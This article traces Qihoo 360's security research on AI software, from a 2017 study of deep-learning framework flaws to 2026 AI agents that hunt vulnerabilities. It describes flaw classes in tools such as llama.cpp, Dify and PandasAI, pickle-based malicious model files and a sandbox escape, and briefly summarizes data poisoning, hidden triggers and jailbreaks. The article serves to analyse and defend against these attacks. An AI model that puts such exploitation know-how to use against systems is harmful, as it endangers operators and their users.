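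The bounds check has to be in OpenCV itself, because an application can hardly protect itself from within the same process. By the time the decoder returns, it may already have overwritten memory or started running the attacker's code. To catch an oversized palette beforehand, the application would have to read the BMP header itself, which means writing part of a second decoder. A careful web service would run OpenCV in a separate process with few privileges, but that only limits the damage.

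## From framework flaws to large-model security, 2017 to 2026

### Flaws in TensorFlow's own code

The 15 flaws in the 2017 paper were all in packages that TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch depend on. Within weeks, in December 2017, TechNode reported that Tencent's Blade team had found a flaw in TensorFlow's own code while reviewing it and had told Google. The team's leader, Yang Yong, warned that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a system built with the affected component. TechNode's article does not describe the flaw, so the warning is hard to assess. Still, the discovery suggests that the 360 paper listed no flaws in TensorFlow's own code because of how the researchers searched, not because there were none.

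Kang Li, one of the 2017 paper's authors, gave talks in 2018 and 2019 on input handling and on attacks through model files, which the paper had discussed only in theory.

A group at 360 called the AIVul Team found flaws in TensorFlow itself. 360's *Google致谢* ("Acknowledgements from Google") lists 38 credits for 2022, most of them for flaws in Chrome and Android. The AIVul Team has 16 of these, 15 with 2022 CVE numbers and one with a 2021 number. Wang Xuan found six of the 15, all in TFLite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. Yu Tian found the other nine, mostly in the code for single operations, such as the one that turns compressed numbers back into ordinary ones.

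Four of the 15 are divide-by-zero errors. Xiao and colleagues had expected fuzzers to miss simple errors like these in a framework's calculations. The list does not record how the AIVul Team found them, so it is unclear whether fuzzers had improved or someone found the errors by reading the code.

### 360's report on large-model software

After ChatGPT came out, 360's researchers moved on to large-model software, the programs used to run, serve and connect large language models and to build applications on them. Their main publication on it, *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on large-model security vulnerabilities"), is undated but probably came out in the last months of 2024. It mentions a talk at the August 2024 Black Hat USA conference, and many of its CVE numbers are from late in the 2024 series, with none from 2025.

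The researchers reported nearly 40 flaws. Their table has 35 rows, 23 of them with CVE numbers. They used 360's own security model to review the code of several open-source projects and assess the risks, then audited the code with the help of the model's reports. They do not separate the model's findings from people's, so their own report is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

| Kind of flaw in 360's table | Rows | Software |
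|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 15 | llama.cpp (3), Horovod (2), BentoML, Dask, D-Tale, H2O.ai, LangFlow, Haystack, vLLM, RAGFlow, Chainer, Vanna |
| Reading or writing files outside the permitted folder | 5 | LangChain, ONNX, ComfyUI-Manager, AgentScope, Composio |
| Input that the program runs as a database query or system command | 4 | PandasAI (3), Intel Neural Compressor |
| Denial of service | 3 | llama.cpp, Ollama, Intel OpenVINO |
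| Escape from a sandbox or container | 3 | Polyaxon (2), Dify |
| Memory corruption | 2 | LightGBM, Triton Inference Server |
| Other | 3 | AnythingLLM, Open WebUI, QAnything |

The flaws on this list are more serious than those from 2017, most of which were labeled "crash" or "denial of service". They are also in AI software itself, whereas the 2017 list counted an image library as part of a framework. Some of the software is only loosely related to large models, though. LightGBM builds decision trees, and D-Tale displays tables of data. The researchers explain flaws in only six of the listed projects and give just a name and a label for the rest, much as the 2017 paper did.

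The researchers sort the risks into a model layer, a framework layer and an application layer. Unlike the 2017 paper's scheme, theirs has no layer for dependencies. Malformed files, the main attack surface in the 2017 paper, come up in only one paragraph, about the text, images and sound that frameworks take in for training. The researchers think an attacker could plausibly slip a malicious file into so much data, but they give no example.

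The model layer covers poisoned training data, hidden triggers, adversarial examples and leaks of private information. Here the researchers mostly summarize other people's work, including a finding that $60 would be enough to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions. They also trace jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, back to the altered panda photograph. None of these problems requires a programming error. The flaws in the researchers' table are in the other two layers.

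### A network message, a model file and a sandbox

llama.cpp is a popular C++ program for running language models on ordinary hardware. One component lets several machines share the work of a single model, passing pieces of the calculation over a network. 360's researchers found that the receiving machine did not properly check these messages. A message could include a memory address, and the program would write to it, which is memory corruption of the most useful kind for an attacker. Combined with related flaws, it allowed remote code execution. The remedy is much like the one for OpenCV's palette: before writing anything, the program has to check that the address and length fall inside memory it has set aside for the purpose. Operators can also keep the service off any network they do not control.

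The researchers thought almost every framework they examined was poorly protected when it ran across several machines. Horovod, which spreads training over a cluster, checked a signature on each message, but they found a way around it. Ray, another system for distributed computing, ran users' code without any authentication. Its developers replied that running code remotely is what Ray is for, and that users must keep it on an isolated network. Python's developers had made a similar argument about wave.py, but the potential harm is greater here because an unprotected cluster gives an intruder the whole machine and a great deal of computing power. The researchers add that attackers had already reached Ray installations through their users' web browsers, so a private network offered less protection than the developers assumed.

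The second case concerns model files. PyTorch, the framework that largely replaced Torch, traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call any Python function. Opening a model from a stranger can therefore run the stranger's code. The researchers describe similar risks in Keras and in TensorFlow's standard format, and conclude that loading an untrusted model amounts to running an untrusted program.

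In April 2024, a security problem became public at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A malicious pickle file, combined with a weakness in the cloud setup, gave access to other customers' data. Model files were therefore a real threat by then, although 360 did not discover this case. Users can refuse models of unknown origin or open them only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few privileges. A file format that stores only numbers avoids this particular problem.

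360's researchers found a flaw, CVE-2024-10252, in the sandbox of Dify, a tool for building applications on language models with little programming. Dify lets users add steps that run Python or JavaScript code, and confines that code with a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the operating system. The researchers escaped the sandbox and could run code outside it with full administrator rights. A fix has to close the gap in the isolation, and running the sandbox without administrator rights would limit the damage from any future escape. The researchers regard OpenAI's approach as more mature. OpenAI uses Google's gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the confined program and the operating system.

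Other flaws in the application layer were ordinary web security mistakes. AnythingLLM, a chatbot program, exposed its owner's passwords for paid AI services to anyone who requested them, because one page had no login check. PandasAI, which answers questions about data, turned a user's words into a database query and ran it unchecked. In this case the language model writes the dangerous command, and a fixed list of forbidden words is unlikely to catch every version.

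### Second thoughts about TensorFlow's flaws

In their large-model report, 360's researchers also reassessed flaws like those the AIVul Team had found. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in China and elsewhere reported many memory errors in TensorFlow, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework. Typically, a few lines of Python could trigger one by calling a particular function with strange values. 360's researchers found that developers had not fixed all of the reported flaws. They also found new ones, and could still crash the latest versions of TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle.

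They suggest two reasons. Every check takes time, and training runs the same code over and over, so a framework that added enough checks would become slower than its rivals. The flaws are also hard to exploit. An attacker would have to make the program call a certain function and choose the values passed to it, which usually only the developer using the framework can do. Someone in that position can probably run code on the machine by simpler means.

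The first reason is given without measurements, and checking the size of an operation's input once should take very little time compared with multiplying large matrices. The second reason is convincing for most applications, but there are exceptions. Someone who can get a model file into a phone app that uses TFLite may control many of the values that reach the framework, without being able to run Python on the phone. Six of the AIVul Team's 15 flaws were in TFLite.

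If the reassessment is right, the many CVEs in a framework's computation code may pose little danger to its users. The 2017 paper's focus on image decoders therefore looks like a good choice, since an attacker can send a web service an image but can seldom choose which TensorFlow function the service calls.

### A wider count, and products to sell

The 360 researchers had chosen which projects to audit, so their table could not show where flaws in large-model software are most common. A joint study with Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), came closer to showing this. The team gathered 4,157 reports from public catalogues, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, they read each of the remaining 597. Two researchers sorted the flaws independently,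 and a third settled disagreements. In an early trial, the first two had an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.91 after the team clarified its categories.

The final set had 529 flaws in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024. Applications accounted for 50.3 percent of the flaws, the software that trains, adapts and serves models for 42.7 percent, and data storage and retrieval for about 7 percent. The most common cause, at 45.7 percent, was poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. Another 25.1 percent came from failing to make input or a model's output safe before using it. Fixes existed for 300 of the flaws, but 8 percent of the fixes did not work, and 34 flaws came back.

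About two thirds of the 597 reports came from huntr, so the percentages partly reflect where bounty hunters thought they could earn money. The figures on repairs are probably more useful. OpenCV's incomplete fix of 2017 had left a second flaw, and Wang and colleagues show that incomplete fixes were still leaving flaws in newer software. They also thought research had concentrated on attacks against models and overlooked the software underneath. Xiao and colleagues had written nearly the same thing more than seven years earlier.

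By the end of 2025 the company was also selling protection for large models. On 8 November Hu Zhenquan, the president of 360's digital security group, launched a white paper on large-model security at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 古 (2025), in *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网*, describes a two-part strategy. A product whose name means "large-model guard" runs outside a model and responds to threats as they arise. Other protections are built into 360's own software for company knowledge bases and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The article reads like an advertisement and reports no tests of whether the products work.

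### The claim to match Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Mythos, an AI model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. 360 responded on 24 June with Tulongfeng, which finds vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. The US government had restricted exports of a less powerful version of Mythos, and Zhou Hongyi argued that China could not leave such a weapon to others, as reported in AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

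Some coverage went further than Zhou did. A summary posted by VUB, a university in Brussels, says 360 claimed to have a bug-finder "that's better than Anthropic's Mythos model". CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) has a similar headline, but in its text Zhou claimed only equal ability at finding flaws and superiority in certain respects. AsiaOne quotes Zhou as claiming "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" and conceding that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. 360 hoped to close that gap with a team of many agents, in which some look for the riskiest parts of a program, others follow data through its files, and others test each suspected flaw in a sandbox.

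As evidence, 360 cited 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105, or 3 percent. Zhou singled out three in Microsoft products: one in Windows that had gone unnoticed for five years, one in Office for eight and one in Excel for ten. These are respectable finds, but they don't show how 360 compares with Mythos. The total also depends on how much software a system examines and what it counts as a flaw.

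Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich analysed 360's earlier claims in April, when the company's total was close to 1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, Benincasa thought the system was significant but lacked the level of reasoning described for Mythos. Benincasa considered it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work. Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one Windows flaw that 360 had claimed. 360 may have found it too, but this is a reason to want names and dates for the other flaws it claimed.

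The flaws reported in AI software are easier to assess. According to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a piece of company publicity, the system found 13 new flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and its developers had confirmed 12 and fixed five. The system also found 23 flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and in ten products derived from it. 360's researchers pointed out that products built on a flawed framework can inherit its flaws. The 2017 paper made the same point about the dependencies of deep learning frameworks.

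The strongest result came in October on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI system has to reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs. Tulongfeng took first place, succeeding in an average of 99.38 percent of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks over three runs, according to 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026). The headline calls this a success rate for discovering flaws, but reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one. The article mentions rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without giving their scores. The same month, Tulongfeng became the first product to pass a Chinese state research institute's evaluation of AI agents that find flaws, as 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports, and 360 put its total at more than 15,000 flaws. On this evidence Tulongfeng is very capable, but 360 has not shown that it finds new flaws better than Mythos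 does.

Disclosure had also changed. Qihoo 360's test files for OpenCV were public in 2017 before users had a fix. Rules China introduced in 2021 require companies and researchers to report flaws to government agencies before making them public. SecurityWeek notes that this effectively passes the flaws to state intelligence.

### How much of this goes back to 2017

360 does not seem to present its later work as a continuation of the 2017 paper. 李 (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, calls Tulongfeng the product of two years of research, which would have begun long after the paper. CBINews traces it to the company's collection of malicious software and 20 years of experience with attacks, a period that covers nearly everything 360 has done.

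The large-model report does not mention the 2017 paper, and its history of framework testing starts in 2020. The omission is partly justified, because that history covers calls to a framework's own functions, whereas the 2017 research targeted the libraries that read a framework's files. But the report also discusses malicious input files without mentioning that Qihoo 360 itself had demonstrated such an attack on a Caffe program.

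There is a better link through the people involved. Deyue Zhang, one of the two 360 researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was in the drafting group for China's national AI security framework of 2020. So were Zhao Liu and Quanchen Zou, who co-wrote the 2025 study as members of 360's AI Security Lab. Zhang probably knew Liu and Zou and may have worked with them, but serving in the same drafting group does not prove that Liu and Zou inherited a research programme. Neither Wang Xuan nor Yu Tian, whom Google credited for the TensorFlow flaws, was an author of the 2017 paper, and the large-model report lists no authors.

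The methods changed more than the subject did. Xiao and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, while the later researchers used a language model to read source code, and Tulongfeng adds agents that test suspected flaws. Given its experience of bug hunting, 360 could have begun its later work on AI software without the paper, just as the Maryland group, and probably Tencent, began theirs independently.
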